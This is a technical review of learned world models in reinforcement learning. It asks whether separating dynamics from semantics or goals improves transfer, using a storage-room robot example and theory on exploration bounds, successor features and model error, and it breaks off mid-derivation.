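# Separating dynamics from semantics in learned world models: effects on generalisation and interpretability

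## What world models learn, and what is being separated

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change when an agent acts in it. The agent, which may be a robot, a game-playing program or a simulated vehicle, uses the predictions to compare actions before taking any of them. Control engineers have long planned with models of a system's dynamics, but the recent interest comes from neural networks that learn such models from experience, often from little more than camera images and a record of actions. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) notes that the term is used for video generators, learned simulators and networks that output actions along with predictions. For questions about reuse, it is more useful to define a world model narrowly, as a model that takes the current situation and an action and returns the next situation.

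A world model has to learn how things move, what they look like, how they affect one another and, in many designs, which outcomes count as success. Most designs put all of this into one network and one vector of numbers. Some researchers argue for keeping knowledge of dynamics (how things move and change) apart from knowledge of semantics (what things mean in a scene or for a goal). They expect such a model to generalise better to new situations and tasks, and to be easier for people to inspect. Whether it does depends on how the two are separated, and the literature uses the same terms for several different separations.

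### A robot in a storage room

Schnürer, Probst and Gross (2022), in *Relate to Predict*, built a small simulated world that they compare to a storage facility where a robot first learns to move objects and only later receives particular jobs. The room is a flat square containing a few coloured shapes. The robot drags an object by clicking on it and then on a second point, and the object moves a fixed fraction of the way there. Pure red objects are locks. They never move, and while one is in the room, no other object of the same shape moves either. For example, a blue square moves when the robot drags it, unless there is also a red square in the room.

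This room can illustrate the basic terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. The *state* is a full description of the room at one moment, here a list of objects with eight numbers each (two for position, three for shape and three for colour). An *action* is what the robot does, here four numbers giving the coordinates of the two clicks. The *transition* is the rule that takes a state and an action and gives the next state, or a probability distribution over next states if the environment involves chance. An *observation* is what the sensors record, such as a camera image, and it may omit part of the state.

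A *reward* is a number that scores what happens, for example 1 when every blue object is in the left corner and 0 otherwise. A *task* is a goal or reward function of this kind. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and reinforcement learning searches for a policy that leads to a high total reward.

The blue square's eight numbers don't include the fact that it is locked, which follows from the rest of the scene. Schnürer and colleagues call this a semantic state, a property that an object has because of its context and that changes how the object responds to actions.

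An agent can learn a policy by trial and error without a world model, but Oh (2026) explains in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* that such a policy is specific to one reward function. A robot given a new task must start learning again, even though the room has not changed. If the robot has learned the transition rule, it can keep that rule and replace the reward function. Oh also distinguishes a trajectory, which is a sequence of real interactions, from a rollout, which is a sequence that the agent simulates with its model.

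### Inside a latent world model

Camera images contain far more detail than a planner needs, so most current designs compress each image into a short vector, the latent state, and learn to predict how that vector changes. DreamerV3 is the standard example of a model with an undivided latent state. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) reports that DreamerV3 beat specialised methods across more than 150 tasks with one configuration, and that it collected diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human data. A later version, Dreamer 4, obtained the diamonds using only recorded data (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*), but DreamerV3 was still a common baseline for separated models in 2026.

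Its world model has six parts. In the formulas, $o_t$ is the image at time $t$, $a_t$ the action, $z_t$ a code for the current image and $h_t$ a running memory of what came before.

| Part | Formula | In the storage room |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ | Adds the last drag to the memory |
| Encoder | $z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$ | Compresses the new camera image into a code |
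| Dynamics predictor | $\hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$ | Guesses that code without the image |
| Decoder | $\hat o_t \sim p(\hat o_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | Redraws the room from the code and memory |
| Reward predictor | $\hat r_t \sim p(\hat r_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | Estimates the reward for the current job |
| Continue predictor | $\hat c_t \sim p(\hat c_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | Estimates whether the episode goes on |

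The sequence model and the dynamics predictor together form the transition model. Training adjusts all six parts at once, using three penalties. The first covers errors in the redrawn image, the reward and the continue signal. The second measures the distance between the dynamics predictor's output and the code that the encoder produces once the image arrives, and trains the predictor to match the code. The third uses the same distance with a tenth of the weight, and trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict. The last two penalties could together make the code perfectly predictable by removing all information about the room. To prevent this, Hafner and colleagues switch both off whenever the distance falls below a small threshold.

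The agent then practises inside the model, starting from a moment in its stored experience. A second network, the actor, proposes an action, the transition model produces the next latent state, and the reward predictor predicts the reward. This repeats for 16 steps without any images. A third network, the critic, learns to estimate the reward that would follow after the sixteenth step. If the model has captured the lock rule, the robot can learn from this practice that dragging a blue square is pointless while a red square is present. When it acts for real, it takes the action the actor proposes without looking further ahead.

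DreamerV3's latent state is undivided: every predictor reads the same pair, $h_t$ and $z_t$, and every penalty shapes it. The design reserves no part of it for "locked", the colour of the floor or the job. In the earlier preprint of the work, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) stopped either the reward and value signals or the image-reconstruction signal from shaping the latent state on 14 tasks, and found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction. This suggests that the latent state holds a good deal of information unrelated to the current job, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to reuse it.

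*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) argues that predicting raw observations far ahead is hard and does not necessarily lead to good control, so its model has no decoder. The model has an encoder, a latent transition model, a reward predictor, a value predictor (which estimates the total future reward) and a policy that suggests actions. All but the policy train together on three errors: the gap between the predicted next latent state and the one the encoder computes from the next observation, the error in the predicted reward, and the error in the predicted value. To act, the agent samples many short action sequences, runs each through the latent model, adds up the predicted rewards and the predicted value of the final state, and shifts its sampling towards the better sequences. After a few rounds, it executes the first action and plans again.

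Leaving out the decoder changes what the latent state has to contain. Suppose the task involves only triangles. A decoder would force the model to keep the red square because it is in the picture. In TD-MPC2, the reward and value for this task do not depend on squares, and the self-prediction error favours latent states that are predictable, whether or not they are complete. The latent state may therefore omit the lock, which is efficient for the triangle task but a problem if the robot later has to move squares. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control and lists transfer across tasks among the open problems.

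When Hansen and colleagues train one model on many tasks, they feed a learned vector identifying the task into all five parts of the model, including the transition model. Tasks with similar vectors tended to share a body or objects more than an objective such as walking or running, so the "task" vector largely described the dynamics. This is harmless for their purpose, because the 80 tasks involve different robots and the model needs to tell them apart. But it shows how readily knowledge of the dynamics mixes with knowledge of the task when nothing in the design separates them.

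### Four separations that share a vocabulary

The oldest-looking cut runs between the dynamics and the goal. Zhu's notation makes it plain by giving the environment and the task separate letters, $e$ and $g$:

$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, e), \qquad r_t = r_g(s_t, a_t)$$

The task appears only in the reward. When the storage robot's job changes from sorting by colour to clearing the left corner, $r_g$ changes but the rules about dragging and locks stay the same. *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026) bases a training procedure on this separation. The parts that describe the world keep learning across tasks, while the parts that determine what the robot should do are reset for each one. The separation is less clean in a trained network, because the reward predictor reads a latent state that the old reward helped to shape. In *Towards Zero-Shot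 Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) describe the latent state's dependence on the reward as full in TD-MPC2 and partial in the Dreamer family. They add that a purely latent state gives users nowhere to write in a new reward, so they insert a layer of named properties between the latent state and the reward.

Schnürer and colleagues cut somewhere else, inside the transition rule itself. They separate how a single object moves from the relations that determine whether it can move:

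$$s^k_{t+1} = T\big([\,s^k_t,\; S(s_t)^k\,],\, a_t\big)$$

Here $s^k_t$ holds the visible features of object $k$. The module $S$ takes the whole scene and returns a few extra numbers for each object, and $T$ predicts the motion of one object at a time. Since $T$ never receives the other objects as input, any information about them must come through $S$. In the storage room, $S$ marks the blue square as locked because a red square is present, and $T$ then predicts that the blue square will stay where it is. Both $S$ and $T$ are part of the transition in Zhu's formula, so separating dynamics from goals does not by itself separate dynamics from semantics in this sense.

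A third group of designs separates motion from appearance. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-training Contextualized World Models with In-the-wild Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to train on ordinary internet videos, where backgrounds and textures vary so much that a model can spend most of its capacity on them. Their model, ContextWM, splits each video into a context $c$ that stays fixed and a latent state $z_t$ that changes:

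$$z_t \sim p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad o_t \sim p(o_t \mid z_t, c)$$

The context $c$ is one frame picked at random from the clip. The decoder uses it to fill in colours, shapes and textures, so the latent state can mainly encode positions and movement. Repainting the storage room would change $c$ but not the rule for dragging.

The locks are hard to place in this separation. A lock's colour and shape never change while the robot drags objects around, so under this design they belong in the context. But the transition model does not receive the context, and without information about the lock it cannot predict whether the blue square will move. Training therefore creates some pressure to keep the lock in $z_t$, and how much of that information stays there depends on how strong this pressure is relative to the pressure to move unchanging features into the context. Wu and colleagues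 describe a closely related problem, in which the position of a stationary target object may end up in the context, where the policy cannot access it. They rely on the reward predictor to bring such information back into the latent state.

A recent robot model avoids the difficulty by loosening the separation. *Learning Robotic World Models with Semantic and Visual Feedback* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) encodes the first scene in 1,280 context tokens and each later frame in only 80 dynamics tokens. The predictor receives both kinds, so it can still use information about a static lock. But this also means that nothing stops it from tying what it learns about motion to how a particular scene looks.

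The remaining cut divides the dynamics into several mechanisms that engineers could recombine. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *BRICKS-WM*, object to DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on the ground that a change of robot forces the whole model to retrain, even when the surroundings are the same. They split the state into an agent part and a background part, joined by an interface signal $u$:

$$p(s^{ag}_t \mid s^{ag}_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\;\, p(u_{t-1} \mid s^{ag}_t, a_{t-1})\;\, p(s^{bg}_t \mid s^{bg}_{t-1}, u_{t-1})$$

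The first factor models the robot's movement, the second translates that movement into something like a push, and the third models how everything else responds to the push. If the storage robot gets a new arm, it should have to relearn only the first two factors. Zhang and colleagues say this requires the new arm to be able to produce interface signals with the same distribution as those the background module was trained on. They also simplify the model by having influence run from the agent to the background, with no explicit channel back. When an arm pulls on a locked box, it meets resistance, and the agent part has to learn that effect from observations. Zhang and colleagues concede that the approach may work less well when objects and the robot act strongly on each other.

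### What "semantics" refers to

The word "semantic" causes confusion because papers use it in different ways. Some papers tie it to the goal. *Semantic World Models* (Berg, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines semantic information as whatever about the future matters for the task, and its model predicts answers to questions such as "Was the blue moon picked up?" instead of images. Wu, Li and colleagues use "task semantics" to mean visible progress towards the robot's instruction, while Hansen and colleagues use the same phrase for the identity of the task. Tamassia and colleagues observe that people usually specify rewards in semantic terms, such as reaching a place or avoiding an unsafe state, and that rewards express what a designer wants rather than an intrinsic property of the environment.

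Schnürer and colleagues say nearly the opposite. They treat the relation between key and lock as generic knowledge that carries over from task to task, with only its role for a given goal differing. In *Disentangled World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extract what they call semantic knowledge from videos with visual distractions. They mean factors such as the colour of an object or the background, which have to do with neither goals nor relations.

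The meaning of "semantics" affects what an engineer should keep when a robot's job changes. If it means the goal, the engineer should keep the dynamics and replace the semantics. If it means relations like locking, the engineer should keep both, because discarding the semantics would destroy the knowledge that took longest to learn. The advice to "separate dynamics from semantics so that the dynamics transfer" is therefore sensible only in the first case.

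Much of the conflict goes away if one distinguishes a property from the value that a task places on it. "Locked" and "in the left corner" describe the state whatever the robot's task is, while the task determines whether a blue square in the left corner earns a reward. The designs mostly keep the two separate, even where the wording blurs them. Tamassia and colleagues keep the named properties from one task to the next and change only the function that turns them into a reward. Berg and colleagues describe their model as task-agnostic. The same model answers every question, and a task is a choice of questions, desired answers and weights. In both cases, however, the choice of which properties to include does depend on the goal. If nobody listed "locked", that property is not available for a later task that depends on it.

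### Three outcomes that go by the name of generalisation

Authors who report that a separated model "generalises" may have measured any of three things.

The most modest form of generalisation is better prediction on new inputs. Schnürer and colleagues trained a model on objects with five shapes and tested its predictions on 22 unseen shapes. They gave the robot no task. They treat accurate prediction as a proxy for the upper limit of what a policy could later achieve, and leave transfer to new tasks for future work. *AnyGoal* (2026), a benchmark of control tasks with shifted goals, covers a case that is no easier, even though every state factor and action is familiar from training and only their combinations are rare in the expert demonstrations. In Push-T, a block-pushing task, the tested model responded too weakly to changed actions in regions where the demonstrations were biased, which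 suggests that it had learned shortcuts rather than reusable dynamics. Such a model can appear accurate on recordings of experts, which contain few unusual actions, but still give wrong predictions to a planner that has to consider them.

Faster learning of new tasks is different because the robot gets a new task and can practise it. The measure is how much practice it needs. Wang and colleagues, the ContextWM paper, and Hansen and colleagues all measure transfer this way. Hansen and colleagues pretrained TD-MPC2 on 70 tasks and then continued training it on each of ten others. After 20,000 steps in the new environment, it scored about twice as high as a model trained from scratch.

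Zero-shot transfer means performing a new task with no further interaction with the real environment. Tamassia and colleagues allow the agent to search for a plan inside its model, or even to train a new policy there, before it acts. They also assume that the dynamics stay the same and that the user supplies the new reward as a function of properties the model already has. For example, the user might tell the storage robot, in coordinates it already tracks, that the goal is now the right corner, and the robot must then succeed on its first real attempt. This definition does not cover transfer to an unfamiliar warehouse.

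Success on one of these measures does not guarantee success on another. A robot may predict every lock correctly and still fail a new job because small errors in position add up over a long plan. It may also succeed on the first attempt with a poor model of locks if the job involves no locked objects. Some designs make certain outcomes impossible. The agent module of BRICKS-WM has to learn a new arm from scratch, so after such a change the module can at most learn faster.

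Faster learning alone is a weak argument for separation. TD-MPC2 has one latent state for everything and feeds the task into its transition model, yet pretraining still doubled its score on the ten held-out tasks. To attribute a gain to separation, an experiment has to compare the separated model with an undivided one that had the same pretraining.

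## Theory: what a separated model saves on a new task

Reusing a transition model saves samples if only the reward changes between tasks and an agent that knows the transitions and the reward can compute a good policy without further practice. The agent then learns the transitions once, and for each later task it only has to learn the new reward and compute a policy. If the transitions take $C_{dyn}$ samples to learn and each reward takes $C_{rew}$, then $n$ tasks take $n(C_{dyn}+C_{rew})$ samples when the agent starts afresh each time and $C_{dyn}+nC_{rew}$ when it reuses the transitions. With reuse, the average number of samples per task falls towards $C_{rew}$ as $n$ grows.

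Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) formalise this argument in *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* for robots that learn many tasks at once. They add that an agent without a world model gets conflicting training signals when two tasks require different actions in similar states, whereas a transition model can learn from both. Their own agent doesn't fully rely on the premise, because, like TD-MPC2, it feeds a learned task vector into the dynamics network.

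The conclusion follows if the premises hold exactly. In practice the agent has only an approximate model, learned from limited data, and it may have to learn the new reward as well. Most of the theory is about how much these departures weaken the conclusion.

### Counting the storage room

A simplified storage room has five squares. Each square is in one of five places (the centre or one of the four sides) and is either red or blue, which gives it ten possible states. The robot has four actions, each of which tilts the floor in a different direction and makes every unlocked square slide one place. As before, red squares are locks.

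An undivided table needs an entry for every combination of room arrangement and action. With $10^5$ arrangements and four actions, that is 400,000 entries, and the robot has to try each one at least once. If the robot instead uses one table for all squares, with a flag for whether a given square is locked, the table has only $10 \times 2 \times 4 = 80$ entries. It also fills up faster, because each tilt gives the robot five examples, one per square.

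The small table is correct only if

$$p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)=\prod_{k=1}^{5}T\big(s^k_{t+1}\mid s^k_t,\,f^k_t,\,a_t\big),$$

where $s^k_t$ is the state of square $k$ and $f^k_t$ is its flag, computed from the whole scene. In words, all squares obey the same rule $T$, and once the robot knows a square's own state, its flag and the action, the other squares tell it nothing more about where that square will go. Collisions break this assumption. If a tilt pushes two squares towards a place that has room for one, the outcome for each depends on the other. A designer could add a second flag for "blocked" and double the table to 160 entries, but only after noticing the problem.

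The robot also has to learn what sets the flag. If it learns this separately for every arrangement, it needs a table of 100,000 rows, and most of the saving is gone. If it knows that locking works in pairs, so that a square in one state either does or doesn't lock a square in another state, 100 entries are enough and the total is 180. The saving therefore depends on the relation having a simple form and on the learner being built to look for that form. The flag is also unlabelled, so the robot has to infer it from squares that fail to move. Whether the data determine the flag is a question of identifiability.

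This saving comes from dividing the transition rule by object, not from separating the transitions from the goal, and the robot benefits from it on its first task. Once the robot has filled the table with 400,000 entries, that table transfers to a new goal just as well as the small one. The ratio of 400,000 to 80 indicates how much a built-in separation could save, but the actual saving may be far smaller with a neural network, because an undivided network may learn to treat the five squares alike even without a built-in separation.

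### The price of being ready for any goal

An agent that learns transitions for later use doesn't know which parts of the environment will matter. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) works out how much extra exploration the agent needs as a result. The agent first explores for some number of episodes without seeing any reward. It then receives a reward function and must find a policy whose expected total reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best, using only the data it already has.

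During exploration, their algorithm defines its own reward for each state and time step, which is 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, and learns policies that get there as often as possible. It then replays a random mixture of these policies, tries random actions on arrival, and counts the resulting transitions. These counts give an estimated transition table, which any standard planner can combine with a reward. The algorithm can neglect states that no policy has more than a tiny chance of reaching, because they hardly affect the total reward.

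Later work tightened the bounds. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) gives the following figures, without constants and logarithmic factors. Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. The transition rule may vary from step to step.

| What the agent has to be ready for | Episodes of exploration |
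|---|---|
| One reward, known from the start | $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ |
| A fixed list of rewards, hidden during exploration | $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ |
| Any reward whatsoever | $H^3S^2A/\epsilon^2$ |

Preparing for any reward takes $S$ times as much data as learning for one known reward. An agent with one known reward needs only one number for each state and action, the average value of the next state. An agent that may face any reward needs the probability of every possible next state, which is $S$ numbers. Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this increase. In their construction, a state leads to many end states with almost equal probability. A later reward can assign any values to these end states, and tiny differences in probability then determine which action is best. To be prepared for every reward, the agent has to learn all the probabilities at many such states.

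If an agent learned $n$ tasks separately, it would need $n$ times the amount in the table's top row. General exploration would therefore pay for itself after about $S$ tasks, which in the simplified storage room means 100,000. This would be a poor bargain for most robots, but the middle row changes the calculation. Jin and colleagues had left open whether a limited set of rewards, chosen in advance, would be cheaper to prepare for. Li and colleagues proved that it is. As long as the number of rewards grows no faster than some power of $S$, $A$ and $H$, and the rewards don't depend on the data, one round of exploration serves all of them at the price of one. The second task already repays the effort. (The result holds only for small $\epsilon$, since the algorithm begins with a preliminary stage whose cost grows steeply with $S$.)

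Which row applies depends on how people choose the tasks. An owner who picks next month's jobs without looking at the robot's data is in the case that needs less data. A designer who watches the robot, adjusts the reward and tries again is closer to the case that needs more, because each new reward depends on what the robot learned. This kind of trial and error is one of the uses Jin and colleagues had in mind.

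The extra factor of $S$ is also specific to tables, in which nothing learned about one state applies to another. In a *linear* Markov decision process, the transition probabilities are a linear function of known features of the state and action. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) reports that exploring such environments without a reward is no harder than exploring them with one. Sharing what is learned across states may also reduce the extra exploration in the storage room, although none of these bounds covers that case directly. With one table shared by all squares, the robot has to learn probabilities over ten next states instead of 100,000.

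All of this assumes that the agent is given the new task's reward. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) compares a planner, which learns shared transitions from $K$ episodes spread over many tasks, with an imitator, which copies an expert's actions. If the rewards are known, the planner's shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$ on every task, however many tasks there are. In the worst case, the imitator's shortfall grows with the number of tasks, because it can't use an expert's action in one task to learn about the others. But the imitator improves faster with data, so the planner does better only when the number of tasks exceeds roughly $H^4SA/\epsilon$, which is enormous for any large table. The planner also loses its advantage if it has to estimate each task's reward separately, because it then does worse as the number of tasks grows too. The paper's robot avoids this estimation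 by using a vision-language model to judge from a predicted image whether the task has succeeded.

A second theorem in the same work holds regardless of the amount of data. Zhang, Huang and Du construct a family of tasks in which the transitions and rewards have a compact description, but the best action switches back and forth many times as the task changes gradually. A policy that takes the task as an input has to represent all those switches, which a policy of limited complexity can't do however it is trained. A planner stores only the compact description and works out the best action when it is given the task. This supports separating transitions from goals more strongly than sample counts do, though the environment was built to show this effect.

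### Successor features: a partial separation

Planning takes time, and researchers have looked for a way to reuse knowledge of the dynamics without it. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the assumption that every reward of interest is a weighted sum of the same features:

$$r(s,a,s')=\phi(s,a,s')^{\top}w.$$

In the storage room, $\phi$ might have two entries, one that equals 1 when a particular blue square is in the left corner and another that equals 1 when it is in the right corner. The weights $w$ then say what the job is. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the total reward that an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards, with a reward $i$ steps later multiplied by $\gamma^i$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Substituting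 the formula for the reward gives

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{i\ge 0}\gamma^i\,\phi_{t+i+1}^{\top}w\Big]=\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{i\ge 0}\gamma^i\,\phi_{t+i+1}\Big]^{\top}w=\psi^\pi(s,a)^{\top}w.$$

Because $w$ is constant, it moves outside the sum. The remaining factor, $\psi^\pi$, predicts how much of each feature the agent will encounter, and Barreto and colleagues call its entries *successor features*. When the task changes, the agent can replace $w$ and immediately compute how well its old policy would do.

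The superscript $\pi$ is the catch. The forecast satisfies

$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\psi^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\big],$$

and the last term contains the action that the policy would take next. Suppose the robot has learned to keep the blue square in the left corner, and that $\gamma$ is 0.9. Once the square is there, the forecast is $(10, 0)$, since $1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots=10$. If the new job is the right corner, with $w=(0,1)$, the old policy is worth 0. This is correct, but it doesn't tell the robot how to get the square to the right corner. A transition model would, because the robot could try out drags that its old policy never made. Successor features separate the reward weights from everything else, but they leave the dynamics mixed with a behaviour that the robot learned for an earlier goal.

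Barreto and colleagues reduce the problem by storing successor features for several policies. In each state, the agent scores every action under every stored policy with the new weights and takes the action with the highest score. They prove that the result is at least as good as the best stored policy, apart from approximation error, and that its shortfall from the optimum on task $i$ is at most

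$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\min_j\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert+\epsilon\Big).$$

The bound depends on the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights the agent has trained on, so it guarantees good performance on tasks that resemble old ones. For the move from the left corner to the right, the distance is $\sqrt{2}$ and the bound is about 28. No policy can earn more than 10, so the bound guarantees nothing here. The method works well when the agent has trained on enough nearby tasks. In a four-room maze whose rewards changed 250 times, it earned more than twice the average reward of an earlier method for reusing policies.

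The choice of features sets another limit. A later article, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019), extends the guarantees to rewards that are not exact weighted sums of the features. But *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026), which analyses a related method for predicting what actions change, shows that more data doesn't eliminate the error. Part of the error comes from imperfect predictions and shrinks as they improve. Another part is proportional to how much of the reward the features can't express, and remains even if every prediction is perfect. For example, if the robot has no feature for "near the door", it can't evaluate a job that depends on being near the door.

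### How model errors grow with the horizon

A transition model lets the agent search for new behaviour, but the search is only as good as the model. The standard result on this is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in their work on exploration. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it as follows. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model's reward is never off by more than $\epsilon_R$, and its next-state probabilities differ from the true ones by at most $\epsilon_T$ in total. Then, for any policy, the value that the model predicts differs from the true value by at most

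$$\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. The effect of reward errors grows in proportion to this horizon, but the effect of transition errors grows with its square, because a wrong state now leads to wrong rewards at every later step.

Lobel and Parr show that the lemma is too pessimistic over long horizons. It allows the model to misplace fresh probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than there is. They track instead how much the predicted and true distributions still overlap. After $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$, which leads to the bound

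$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}.$$

This bound cannot be improved, because there is a pair of environments that reaches it exactly. An agent usually has to find the best policy, not just evaluate a given one. The bound on its loss is then twice as large, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one the agent picks. The table gives the bounds for a model with perfect rewards that misplaces 1% of the probability at each step ($\epsilon_T=0.02$).

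| Discount $\gamma$ | Highest possible value | Original bound | Tight bound | Possible loss from planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 | 99.5 |

A 1% error reduces the value by at most a sixth when the horizon is about ten steps, but could eliminate nearly all of it when the horizon is a hundred.

When states are continuous, the error's growth depends on whether the environment magnifies small differences. If one step can multiply the distance between nearby states by up to $L$, with $L$ above 1, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* estimates that a one-step error of $\epsilon$ grows to roughly $\epsilon L^H/(L-1)$ after $H$ steps. With $L=1.2$, the error grows about 90-fold over the 16 steps of a DreamerV3 rollout and about 45,000-fold over 50 steps, so designers keep imagined rollouts short.

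*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to agents that also learn the reward. Its bound has separate terms for the transition error and the reward error, and the transition error is multiplied by a coefficient that increases with how sharply the reward changes between neighbouring states. The same transition model can therefore be accurate enough for one task but not for another. An error of a centimetre hardly matters when a robot has to clear the left half of a room, but it does when the robot has to fit a square into a slot.

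Worst-case bounds like these are a poor guide to typical losses. Timor and colleagues' bound held in all 525 simulated configurations they checked, but in the median case it was about 65 times larger than the actual error. It also applies only when small differences between states don't grow much over time, which rules out many physical tasks.

The more serious problem for transfer is that these bounds use the model's largest error in any state, whereas training usually reduces its average error over the states the agent has visited. A new goal can send the agent to states it has not visited. *Memphis* (2026), which uses a world model to simulate business dealings and score agents on them, derives a version of the lemma that weights each error by how often the agent reaches the situation where it occurs. It also distinguishes errors in situations the data cover, which more data would reduce,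 from errors in situations the data do not cover.

Suppose the storage robot learned its model while clearing the left corner and never had reason to approach a red triangle on the right. Its model may be excellent for every job on the left but still be wrong about triangles. If the new job is to move a blue triangle, errors that hardly mattered before now determine the outcome. Planning makes this worse because the robot picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, which favours plans whose reward the model overestimates. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes planners that assign high value to trajectories that could never succeed in reality. Jin and colleagues' algorithm uses elaborate exploration to prevent this, but most world models have been trained without anything like it.

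Current models also struggle in unfamiliar states, but tests suggest that prediction error may be a poor measure of this problem. In *stable-worldmodel* (2026), even modest shifts away from the training data sharply reduced planning success. Prediction error rose with the shift, but on the block-pushing task Push-T, the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. A low average error is therefore weak evidence that a model will be useful for a new goal.

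### The case for modelling only what matters

So far the aim has been a model that predicts everything. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is often the wrong aim. An agent uses its model to compute values, and the calculation it repeats is

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\big],$$

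which updates an estimate $v$ of how good each state is, by looking one step ahead under policy $\pi$. Grimm and colleagues call two models *value equivalent*, for a set of policies and a set of functions $v$, if this calculation gives the same result with either model. As far as those policies and functions are concerned, the agent has no reason to prefer one model to the other, and it can use whichever is simpler.

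Much of a real environment has no influence on the task. A model that predicts the pattern on the storage room's floor uses capacity on something that will never change a decision. Grimm and colleagues prove that when capacity is limited, fitting the transitions as closely as possible can select a model that gives wrong values, even if the agent's class of models contains one that gives perfectly correct values. In their experiments, they trained models with restricted capacity to match either transitions or values. Matching values led to better policies on two small grid games and a pole-balancing task, and the advantage tended to be largest when capacity was most restricted.

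The bounds on exploration also suggest that a general model adds little if the agent will only ever have one task. A learner with one known reward needs $S$ times fewer episodes than one that must prepare for any reward, because it learns average values instead of full distributions. MuZero, a DeepMind program, successfully learned board games and Atari games with a transition model that has no training target of its own. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, only MuZero's predictions of reward, value and policy enter the training objective. Some methods use no model at all. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) points out that delayed Q-learning, which never represents the transitions, has guarantees comparable to those of model-based methods.

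However, the equivalence holds only for the functions in the chosen set and their weighted sums. In the earlier example of a robot whose job involves only triangles, a model with the lock rule for squares and a model without it give the same value to every plan. They are value equivalent for this job, so the robot may end up with either, and the model without the rule will make wrong predictions once the robot has to move squares. This possibility follows from the definition. Grimm and colleagues' experiments don't measure how often it occurs in trained networks, because they test each policy on the reward used to train the model.

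Even on a fixed task, value-based training can produce wrong values in environments that involve chance, because some of its losses favour models with too little randomness. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) shows this bias in a family of losses, including MuZero's, when they are minimised on sampled data.

The two positions converge as the number of tasks grows. Grimm and colleagues count how much of the transition table a set of value functions determines. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the table has about $S^2A$ free numbers. Each new value function, checked against all the actions, fixes about $SA$ of them, provided it isn't a weighted sum of earlier ones. One function therefore fixes about $1/S$ of the table, and $S$ independent functions leave only the true transitions. The exploration bounds for one known reward and for any reward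 differ by the same factor of $S$.

Similar results from 2026 apply to agents with no explicit world model. According to *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, an agent trained on sufficiently diverse rewards implicitly encodes the transitions in its values. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* also acknowledges that a value network that receives the task as an input can recover the same information about actions as the paper's own method, if its training rewards are rich enough. The separated method saves reward labels, because it learns the effects of actions once and without them. Separation should therefore help most when an agent has trained on few goals and will face many, and help less as the training goals become more varied.

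## Theory and synthetic tests: whether training finds the intended separation

The savings in the storage room depend on each part of the model holding the knowledge its designer intended. Training only adjusts the model until its predictions are accurate, and a model can predict accurately even when its parts hold something quite different from what their labels suggest.

### Why a good fit leaves the factors open

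Suppose every image of the room depends on two numbers, the horizontal position of a blue square, $z_1$, and the brightness of the lamp, $z_2$. They vary independently, and each has a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

$$u=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

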